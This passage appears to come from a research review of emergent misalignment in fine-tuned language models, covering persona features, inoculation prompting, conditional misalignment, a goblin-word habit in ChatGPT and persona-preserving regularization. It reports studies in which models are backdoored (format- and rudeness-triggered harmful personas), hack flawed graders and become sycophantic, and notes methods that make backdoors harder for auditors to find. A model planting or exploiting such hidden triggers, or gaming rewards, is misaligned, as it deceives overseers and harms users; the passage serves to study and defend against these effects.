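Another of Nadaf's tests gives weaker support. It measured how far the first training step would shift probability from aligned to misaligned answers. Insecure code caused a larger shift than the same code with an educational request, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift they shared. A step on harmless chat caused an even larger shift. All of these results come from one medium-sized model.

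If the persona features predate fine-tuning, they presumably come from the pretraining text. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features, using an open collection because the models' own training data are secret. The top documents included many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on instruction-and-response pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. The format or the machine-written phrasing must therefore contribute, so developers cannot judge a dataset's risk from its subject matter alone.

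### Damage to the other personas

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. Under this persona-model collapse, every character the model plays would become cruder and less stable, whereas after a simple shift towards a villain it could still play its other characters well.

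Four models played 100 personas and answered 30 moral questions ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning on insecure code and in 73% afterwards. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question again as the same persona. Scores on a general knowledge test did not detectably fall, which is evidence against a general breakdown.

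The secure-code controls weaken this evidence. Fine-tuning on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48% and reduced consistency by 60% on average, compared with 75% for insecure code. Most of the instability therefore comes from fine-tuning itself. There is more specific support from Qwen3-235B, whose internal activity across 1,000 persona prompts varied along fewer directions after insecure-code training than after secure-code training, though each kind of training was run only once. The two accounts are compatible, because Costa and Vicente say collapse can accompany the shift towards a darker persona.

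### Disputes about how robust the effect is

Wang and colleagues' results count against an early objection that fine-tuning only removes a model's restraints. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares those restraints to a superego and argues that the model reverts to its default behaviour once insecure code has broken them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. If fine-tuning only removed safety training, this model would have had little to lose. However, it had still learned to act as a helpful assistant, and losing that role could be part of the change.

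Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) question how common the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, they reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure and secure code, twice each. Only the two largest instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs, while three others showed the effect in one run.

In the seven open-model runs that showed misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by their last aligned checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid misalignment by stopping training early.

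This advice is useful, but it does not make small models safe. Insecure code triggers the effect only weakly in small models, but Vetter and colleagues obtained rates of 17% to 35% from bad advice in models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own medical experiments, stopping early avoided the harm in only 67% of cases. Their early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts.

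Other critics look at superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and more risky advice did not bring it back. After the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment from insecure code. Rao and colleagues' result is a reason to check whether such quick recoveries depend on the style of the examples.

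Training on harmless data can also produce misaligned answers. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answer rates of 5.9% after training on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. It cites another study's rate of 4.0% after training on insecure code. A low rate is therefore poor evidence that a dataset contains anything malicious.

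Even the original experiment's main contrast, between training on insecure code and training on the educational version, can disappear. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and training on the educational version led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and may not distinguish lost ability from changed behaviour. Models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways. Every critic who retrained models found the effect, so its existence is not in serious doubt, but percentages from different studies are comparable only if the tests were the same.

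### Acting on what the training data imply

*Out-of-context generalization* occurs when a model acts on information implied by its training data but absent from the prompt. Emergent misalignment may be an example, if a model trained on insecure code infers what sort of assistant would write it.

*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, published by Betley and colleagues in December 2025, gives a clearer example. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the training data included 90 personal questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer is innocuous alone, but together they point to him. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. Another 3,000 examples were ordinary tasks with harmless answers.

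After this training, GPT-4.1 normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a prompt asked for the unusual format, the model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. The format had become a backdoor trigger, although the biographical examples made up less than 3% of the data. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training and included the trigger in a question about the model's name, 31% of replies contained "Hitler". A filter that checked each training example for harmful content would probably have passed all 90 biographical examples.

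### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation can use a prompt instead of a frozen adapter. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, and leave the prompt out afterwards.

Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English, often still in capitals. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow tasks.

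Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This is consistent with how the gradient is calculated. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p, so a prompt that raises p from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces the gradient from 0.9 to 0.1.

The experiments also show that the prompt's meaning matters. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar one without that detail did not. In another test, a prompt that relied on an invented fact worked only after the researchers taught the model that fact.

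A less reassuring explanation is that the model may learn the trait in full but also learn to show it only when the inoculation prompt is present, which Riché and Warncke call conditionalization. Tan and colleagues found early signs of this, since prompts such as "You write insecure code" could bring misalignment back.

### Misalignment that returns under related prompts

Dubiński and colleagues tested this possibility for three remedies: inoculation prompting, mixing harmless data into the training set, and training on harmless data afterwards. For each remedy, they compared responses to ordinary prompts with responses to prompts that resembled the training data. They call the result *conditional misalignment*, meaning misalignment that appears only when the prompt resembles the training data.

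In one experiment, GPT-4o's training data mixed poisonous fish recipes with harmless recipes for other dishes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, 8.7% of the model's answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none for a user who was bored on a road trip. In other experiments, the cue for misaligned answers was a system prompt that asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, or a note that the user was preparing a class.

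| Training | Model | Ordinary prompts | Related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for educational purposes | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Hitler biography with an inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% |

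Training on 10,000 harmless chats left very little misalignment, even under the coding prompt. Mixing harmless chat into the training set was far less effective. When it made up 80% of the set, more than a fifth of the answers were still misaligned once the cue was present. The educational data, which seemed safe in the original experiment, also left a trigger in GPT-4.1, but almost none in GPT-4o (0.3%).

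Inoculation gave the most erratic results. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the Hitler data with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models rarely or never gave Hitler as their name without a system prompt, but they did so almost every time when the inoculation prompt was restored, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought back the persona in up to 90% of replies from some training runs and in none from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring it back. With a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona, so the wording used in training makes a large difference.

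Two changes to the training data reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions, its misalignment rate under the restored inoculation prompt was 21.6% with examples written by another model and 11.6% with examples it had written itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each answer reduced the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier set-up without the reasoning.

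Anthropic uses inoculation in training its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in that setting. The same report found that later safety training on chat removed misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model carried out tasks.

Adding clean data can even create a trigger. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating at coding tests, all with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as an untrained one. When they then trained on a mixture of 20% cheating examples and 80% clean examples without the prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 16%.

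They explain this with a regression model. In simplified form, the strength of the trait is

y = w₁ · task + w₂ · trigger

In the poisoned data, task and trigger always occur together (both equal 1), so a task weight of w₁ = 1 and a trigger weight of w₂ = 0 fit perfectly. With these weights, the trigger has no effect on unrelated questions, where the task is absent. Adding clean examples, which have the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, forces w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1, so the trigger produces the trait on any question. Auditing only the poisoned examples, or a model trained only on them, would not reveal this effect.

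### Narrowing and predicting the triggers

Clean examples can also confine an unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) introduced stratified inoculation prompting, in which the developer identifies a small set of training examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The developer pairs these clean examples with many different system prompts, including some that forbid the unwanted trait, and gives all other examples the usual inoculation prompt. In the main experiments, the clean examples were 5% of the dataset, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training.

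Tests of the method used LoRA adapters and six pairs of traits, such as historical context combined with dangerous sports advice. In every pair, the unwanted trait leaked less than with ordinary inoculation when prompts did not ask for it. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average. Emergent misalignment was lower in all three set-ups with harmful advice.

Leakage rose substantially when Dymkiewicz and colleagues put examples with the unwanted trait into the clean set, but inoculating a few clean examples by mistake did little harm. The method also leaves the trait available to anyone who asks for it. The regression model would predict this, because contrasting examples associate the trait more strongly with its trigger.

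Testers who do not know the trigger need a way to guess which prompts are dangerous, and similar wording does not predict this reliably. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, instead used the model's hidden state just before it began its reply. They measured the cosine similarity between this state and the average hidden state for the inoculated training examples.

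The 7-billion-parameter model in the study gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time under the inoculation prompt. Part of the rise may come from that prompt's explicit request for malice. Across a range of prompts, similarity in activity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the text. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. For a habit of writing in capitals, the correlation for activity similarity was at least 0.90 in both models, while the correlation for text similarity was slightly negative. The study does not establish that similar activity causes the trait to return, but testers could use activity similarity to choose which prompts to try.

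Further training may remove some triggers. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained three inoculated models to respond to the inoculation prompt with the same answers they had given without it. Misalignment under the prompt fell to near zero, and paraphrases of the prompt also lost their effect. Each test used only 40 answers, too few to rule out a misalignment rate of several per cent.

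Kwon and colleagues' measure requires the inoculated training examples, and Gautam and colleagues' method requires the inoculation prompt. The developer who trained an adapter has the examples and the prompt, but someone who downloads the weights may not have either.

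## How behaviour trained under one persona reaches the others

In most experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers deliberately choose harmful data to start with. In April 2026, OpenAI described a harmless habit that spread unintentionally from one ChatGPT persona to the others.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the Nerdy personality.

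Replies under the Nerdy setting made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They had about 78 times as many mentions per reply as replies under the other settings, but a third of all mentions came from those other settings.

The Nerdy system prompt includes an instruction to use playful language, which explains part of the habit. The rest came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI had designed one of the scores to encourage the Nerdy style. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare replies to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the replies with creature words got higher Nerdy scores.

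OpenAI applied this reward only to replies written under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading beyond those replies, staff tracked creature words during training both with the prompt and without it. The two rates grew by nearly the same proportion. As an invented example, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of replies with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.01% to about 0.04% of replies without it.

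This pattern would arise if training raised the model's score for "goblin" by a similar amount whatever the prompt. A model gives every possible next word a score, and adding a constant to one word's score multiplies that word's odds by the same factor in every context. Use of "goblin" would then grow by a similar proportion everywhere and still be far more common under Nerdy.

The habit could also spread through training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' replies as training examples for later models, so creature words rewarded in one round of training could enter the next round's data. A search of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that setting off.

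OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking became less common. Removing a prompt does not change a model's weights, however. For future training, OpenAI dropped the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction not to talk about creatures to the model's Codex prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice.

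The comparison with and without the prompt is good evidence that the habit spread during training, but it does not measure how much the Nerdy reward contributed. Measuring that would require a second training run without the reward, and OpenAI does not report one. The figures for GPT-5.5 also do not separate the effect of reused replies from other changes between the two models.

ChatGPT's personas in this case were prompts given to one set of weights. If Nerdy had been a separate adapter on a frozen base model, the habit could have reached other users only if Nerdy's replies were reused as training data.

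### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Some habits trained under a system prompt appear only under that prompt, while others appear under every prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that this depends on how close the prompt's persona is to the default one. In their account, the default persona is a shared component that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt, and a persona such as a noir detective adds a local component. Training under a prompt close to the default changes the shared component, so the new behaviour spreads, whereas training under a distant persona mostly changes the local component.

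A small experiment motivated the idea. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests lowered the rate only to 26.2%. Before this training, a prompt telling it to accept everything raised the rate to only 76.1%. In both cases, the default behaviour partly persisted despite instructions to do the opposite.

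To measure how far a behaviour spreads, Zhao and colleagues define the *narrowness* of training under a system prompt s:

Δ(s) = B(s) − average of B(s′) over the other prompts s′

Narrowness is the rate of the trained behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, excluding prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. When Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, a narrowness of 16.6 percentage points. A low value means the behaviour has spread widely only if the model has learned it, since a model that never mentions goblins also scores zero.

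The other quantity is the distance between personas. Zhao and colleagues ran the untrained model on the same 10,000 web texts under each system prompt and averaged its hidden states at the last position before the reply. They call this average the prompt's persona vector. The persona distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between this vector and the one for no system prompt, averaged over a band of middle layers.

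The main experiment covered four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting how a task is scored instead of solving it). The sycophancy training examples praised users who had correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the test measured how often the model also confirmed wrong answers. The researchers trained a separate rank-32 LoRA adapter for each combination of behaviour, system prompt (15 in total) and base model (Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), which made 120 fine-tuned models.

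Behaviour learned under more distant prompts tended to stay narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Squaring these suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme cases, were lower (0.60 and 0.47), so a few very distant prompts may produce much of the correlation.

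In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice under four unusual prompts, then measured how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions. With the prompt "The session number is 849172.", a perfectly reliable cue, the rate was 57.1% when the prompt was present and 48.8% when it was absent. With a prompt that described a homunculus made by alchemy, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%. The homunculus prompt confined the behaviour much better, which suggests that personas matter and that unusual prompts are not simply easier cues for the model to tie a behaviour to. However, the experiment compared only four prompts.

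### Which part of the prompt carries the behaviour

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the shared and local components inside the model. A chat prompt consists of the system prompt, the user's message and a short header that marks the start of the assistant's reply. The header is the same under every persona. The researchers ran a fine-tuned model and, at one layer, replaced its internal activity with that of the untrained model on the same input. They replaced it either at the start of the prompt, which includes the system prompt, or at the header. If the behaviour then became rarer, it had depended on the activity they replaced.

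In models where the goblin behaviour was narrow, replacing the activity at the system prompt removed much of it, while replacing the activity at the header had little effect. The model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", where the behaviour spread widely, showed the opposite pattern. For reward hacking, the header mattered more than the system prompt in most models. In the helpful-assistant version, replacing the header activity at a single middle layer cut hacking from 72% to 46%.

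This fits the account, because the header is present under every persona and so could carry a shared one. But the result may be partly true by definition, since a behaviour that appears under every system prompt can hardly depend on the wording of one of them and must depend on something they have in common. The patching shows where that common influence passes through the network, but not that it is a persona.

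### How earlier training widens later spread

The goblin case is hard to explain on this account. One of the 15 prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human." When Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit under this prompt, it stayed narrow, with a score of 61.9, even though it had spread in ChatGPT.

Training history may explain the difference. In another experiment, the researchers first trained a behaviour with no system prompt and then trained it again under one of three persona prompts. Each cell below gives the rate of the behaviour under the persona prompt, followed by its average rate under the other prompts.

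| Training | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% / 46.4% | 60.5% / 52.3% | 74.2% / 64.5% |
| Persona prompt | 63.8% / 0.4% | 67.1% / 46.1% | 78.0% / 27.0% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% / 68.0% | 77.5% / 70.8% | 76.8% / 71.0% |

With persona training alone, goblins appeared in only 0.4% of replies under other prompts. When the same training followed the first stage, it raised that rate from 46.4% to 68.0%, so what the model learned in the second stage now spread to other prompts. The evidence that reward hacking spreads this way is weaker. The second stage raised its rate under other prompts only from 64.5% to 71.0%, and nearly all of the hacking under those prompts came from the first stage.

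Results from pairs of different behaviours are more telling, because the first stage does not teach the behaviour measured in the second. Training on goblins before sycophancy reduced the narrowness of the sycophancy training from 20.7 to 7.4 and moved the persona prompts' vectors closer to the default.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the distance directly. They first trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a persona prompt exactly as it would with no system prompt. After that, they trained it on one of the target behaviours under that persona. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of persona and behaviour.

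For the nerdy mentor prompt, this training cut the distance to the default by 94%. Narrowness fell from 18.5 to −0.1 for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for talk of goblins. So a habit could still be confined to a persona that was almost identical to the default by this measure. Perhaps talk of goblins suits a playful mentor so well that the model still associates it with that character.

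As a control, the researchers also made one unrelated persona imitate another. This hardly changed the mentor's distance to the default, but the narrowness of sycophancy training still fell from 26.0 to 16.9. The narrowness of reward-hacking training rose from 18.5 to 26.0. Some of the effect on sycophancy may therefore come from extra training of any kind. The larger falls after alignment with the default are still good evidence that closeness matters.

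These experiments suggest how a Nerdy habit could have spread in ChatGPT, whose models go through many stages of training. They do not reproduce the case, because OpenAI rewarded the habit through reinforcement learning, while Zhao and colleagues gave the model written examples of it.

### Persona-preserving regularization

If behaviour spreads by changing the default persona, a developer could try to hold that persona still while training another. Zhao and colleagues call their method persona-preserving regularization, or PPR. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

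L = L_task + average over x of D_KL( f₀(·|default, x) ‖ f(·|default, x) )

L_task measures how badly the model fits the training examples under the persona's system prompt. In the second term, f₀ is the original model, f is the model in training, and x is a user's message given with no system prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The second term therefore penalises any change in the model's default replies but leaves the model free to change under the persona prompt. A simpler version adds to the training data replies that the original model wrote under the default prompt.

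The researchers tested PPR on models trained under "You are a helpful assistant", the hardest case because behaviour had spread most easily from that prompt. In Qwen, goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% of replies to 4.5%, and reward hacking fell from 69.5% to 10.7%. Both behaviours became slightly more common under the training prompt. In Llama, goblins fell from 50.5% to 6.1% and reward hacking from 87.1% to 24.5%. The penalty covered only the default prompt, but the protection extended to other prompts, including a noir detective and a merchant, which is among the better evidence for a shared component.

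PPR can also make a backdoor harder to find. Without PPR, the model in the financial-advice experiment gave misaligned answers 41.5% of the time on average even when the four unusual prompts were absent, so those prompts were poor triggers. With PPR this rate dropped to 3.1%, while the rate with the trigger stayed at about 62%. Dubiński and colleagues found that other remedies can cause this kind of conditional misalignment by accident, but PPR produces it by design whenever the training examples directly teach the bad behaviour.

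Zhao and colleagues got a different result with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. It gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function and the function ran without an error, even if it tested nothing. For this experiment they reversed the order of the two models in the divergence, so that the penalty fell most heavily on replies the original model would rarely have given.

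For example, suppose the original model chose an exploit with probability 0.001, and the model in training now chooses it half the time. If the only alternative is an honest solution, the divergence is about 0.69 in its original form and about 2.8 in its reversed form, so the reversed form penalises the newly discovered exploit about four times as heavily.

The researchers trained a model under a prompt that described an expert programmer. They tested it on 150 new problems with the training prompt, no system prompt, a helpful-assistant prompt and a prompt that forbade reward hacking, and averaged the results over three runs.

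| Method | Correct solutions, average of four prompts | Reward hacking, range over four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 41.8% to 54.7% |
| With a penalty on all change from the original model | 40.3% | 0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23.3% to 45.1% |
| With PPR | 44.2% | 0% to 0.2% |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hacked the grader in 53.6% of its replies even when the prompt forbade it. PPR almost eliminated hacking, even under the training prompt, although it had not weakened behaviour taught by examples under that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a reward can only strengthen an exploit once the model has tried it, so if PPR makes the exploit rare enough during training, the model will seldom be rewarded for it.

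The standard penalty on change also stopped the hacking, so this part of the result is not specific to personas. With PPR, however, the model still improved at programming, and it scored about four percentage points higher than with the standard penalty, or six problems out of 150. Results for single prompts varied by up to 3.8 points between PPR runs, so this advantage needs confirmation on a larger test.

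Inoculation did poorly here, although it greatly reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's training. Zhao and colleagues instead measured whether the cheating itself continued under other prompts. Their inoculation prompt described the loophole in detail, so the model could exploit the grader from the start. Results with inoculation also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points when there was no system prompt.

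### How far the prediction extends

Both models in these experiments are small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and every persona was a fixed system prompt. In real use, a persona can also emerge from a long conversation or a document. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which located the default persona among a model's other characters, includes a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted from its default as a simulated user expressed emotional distress. No one has tested whether persona distance predicts spread when the persona shifts like this.

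Zhao and colleagues also warn that distance predicts only relative narrowness. It can help a developer choose which of two prompts is more likely to confine a habit, but it cannot predict what percentage of other replies will show the habit.

Spread between subject areas is easier to predict in absolute terms. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and tested them in others. The two rates were related by

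Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100% so that the points fall on a line. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, one line fitted all the models and training settings closely (R² = 0.97). When the researchers predicted a model's rates from a line fitted to the other four, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

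Changing the rank of a LoRA adapter barely changed the slope β, so low rank alone doesn't confine unsafe behaviour. The choice of layers to train mattered more. In the example of medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. A developer might therefore limit the spread of unsafe behaviour by placing an adapter in late layers, but sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. They varied the subject of the prompt rather than the persona, so the line cannot replace Zhao and colleagues' measure.

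*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that personas share internal components. The researchers had models choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe on the default assistant. The probe is a simple formula that estimates from internal activity how much the model favours a task. They then applied it to other personas. An "evil" persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but the probe's estimates still correlated at +0.24 with the evil persona's preferences. The probe had therefore picked up something both personas use, though it accounts for only a small part of the evil persona's choices.

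The probe's direction had a much stronger causal effect. In Gemma-3-27B, adding it to the text of one task and subtracting it from the other changed how often personas chose the first task from about 5% to 95%.

These results support a shared component, but it does not necessarily belong to the default persona. Probes trained on any of the seven personas also transferred to the other six, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that a single set of preferences underlies them all. The shared direction could make the evil persona more evil, but it did not measurably make the assistant more evil. A change to a shared component could therefore make another persona worse while the default persona still looks safe.

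### Traits borrowed from fictional characters

In the examples so far, the model learned a behaviour by showing it under some persona. A model can also pick up a trait from a character it writes about. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models to write short stories on request. The stories were in the third person, all the characters were human, and the assistant appeared in none of them.

In one set of 6,000 stories, a helper gave advice to another character. In 100 of them, the other character insulted the helper, who then gave subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Training GPT-4.1 on these stories planted a backdoor triggered by rudeness. The model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

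In another set of stories, helpers gave good advice on spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they enjoyed or disliked the work. No character stated a preference. When asked to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, Kimi-K2.6 chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after training on stories where helpers seemed to enjoy the work, 16% after stories where they seemed to dislike it, and 43% after stories with neutral narration. These models used rank-32 LoRA adapters, so even an adapter trained only to write fiction can change how a model behaves as an assistant.

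The most relevant experiments tested which characters have the most influence. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. In the stories, whenever someone told a character not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters about crows. The researchers repeated the training with the bees and crows swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

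When a user told the trained assistant not to do something, it showed the helpful character's quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. The study calls this difference the affinity effect. It was smallest when the rival character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it. In that case the assistant showed the helpful character's quirk about 30% of the time and the rival's about 20%.

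A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed the preference, making the dismissive character's quirk the more common one. A sarcastic prompt had a similar effect for sarcastic characters. Prompts for a saboteur and for an equal partner mostly just suppressed the helpful character's quirk. The model had therefore learned both quirks and showed the one that matched its current persona.

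The rival character in these stories was sarcastic, wrote numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. In a further test, the researchers added these features to the system prompt one at a time, in two different orders. In both orders, the rival's quirk was more common than the helpful character's once the prompt included two features. With all three, the helpful character's quirk had almost disappeared.

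These results are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' view that similarity between personas affects where a behaviour appears, but they don't fit the hierarchy well. The model learned both quirks while answering the same kind of request for a story, so the distance between system prompts cannot explain why the assistant showed one more than the other. And if the default persona influenced all the others, its talk of bees should have persisted under the dismissive or sarcastic prompts, but it mostly disappeared. The contrasting stories may be partly responsible, since they taught the model to distinguish between the two characters, which goblin training under a single prompt does not do.

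The stories also complicate the leading explanation of emergent misalignment, which treats the assistant as one of many characters learned in pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the same idea to AI assistants in general. On that view, fine-tuning changes the assistant by providing evidence about which character it is. Stories about other people provide no direct evidence about the assistant's character, and probably no character from pretraining habitually mentions bees when forbidden to do something. *Story Imprinting* suggests instead that the model matches its internal state in a conversation to similar states from the stories and continues as the stories did.

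The simpler explanation that behaviour spreads to contexts resembling the training context could also account for much of the evidence for the hierarchy. Kwon and colleagues found that inoculated traits came back most under prompts whose hidden states resembled those in training. If this explanation is right, training close to the default will affect default replies and replies to the many prompts near the default, even if the default persona has no special status.

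If the hierarchy explanation is right, a habit trained under a persona far from the default should mostly stay with that persona. If similarity alone matters, the habit should also spread to other personas that resemble the first, however far they are from the default. Narrowness cannot distinguish the two cases because it averages over all the other prompts. A developer who trains a noir detective should therefore test other hard-boiled characters separately, as well as the default assistant.

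## Adapters trained together or on one another's outputs

Adapters that are active together in training jointly fit the examples. How a developer trains them determines how much of a trait each one learns.

### A toy model of joint training

Let each adapter be a single number, a or b, and let the model's output for an input x be (a + b)x. Suppose every training example shows some trait at full strength, so the correct output is x and a + b must equal 1. With x = 1, the squared error is

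L = ½(a + b − 1)²

In a simple example, two adapters trained together contribute amounts a and b of a trait, and the loss is ½(a + b − 1)². Its slope with respect to either number is a + b − 1, so each training step changes both by the same amount. Starting from zero, they rise together and stop at 0.5 each. If a developer then deletes the second adapter, the model keeps half the trait.

The developer could instead use inoculation, setting b to 1 beforehand and freezing it. The error is then zero from the start, so a stays at 0 and deleting b removes the whole trait. Another option is gradient routing, which limits the parameters each training example can change. If examples of the trait can change only b, then b rises to 1 while a stays at 0.

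| Training | a | b | Trait left after deleting b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b frozen at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b frozen at 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Only b learns from the trait's examples | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that two complete weight updates would behave like a and b. If a layer computes (W + Δ1 + Δ2)x, the loss depends only on the sum, so every example gives Δ1 and Δ2 the same gradient.

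LoRA adapters are a partial exception. Call the shared gradient G and the step size η, and leave out the scaling constant. Since B1 starts at zero and A1 at random values, the first step gives

ΔW1 = −ηG A1ᵀA1

The second adapter follows the same formula with A2 in place of A1. Both adapters therefore start to learn the same change, but each can respond only to the input directions that its own random matrix covers. Ward and colleagues found that behaviour separated less cleanly between paired LoRA adapters than between paired small networks that each had their own nonlinear units.

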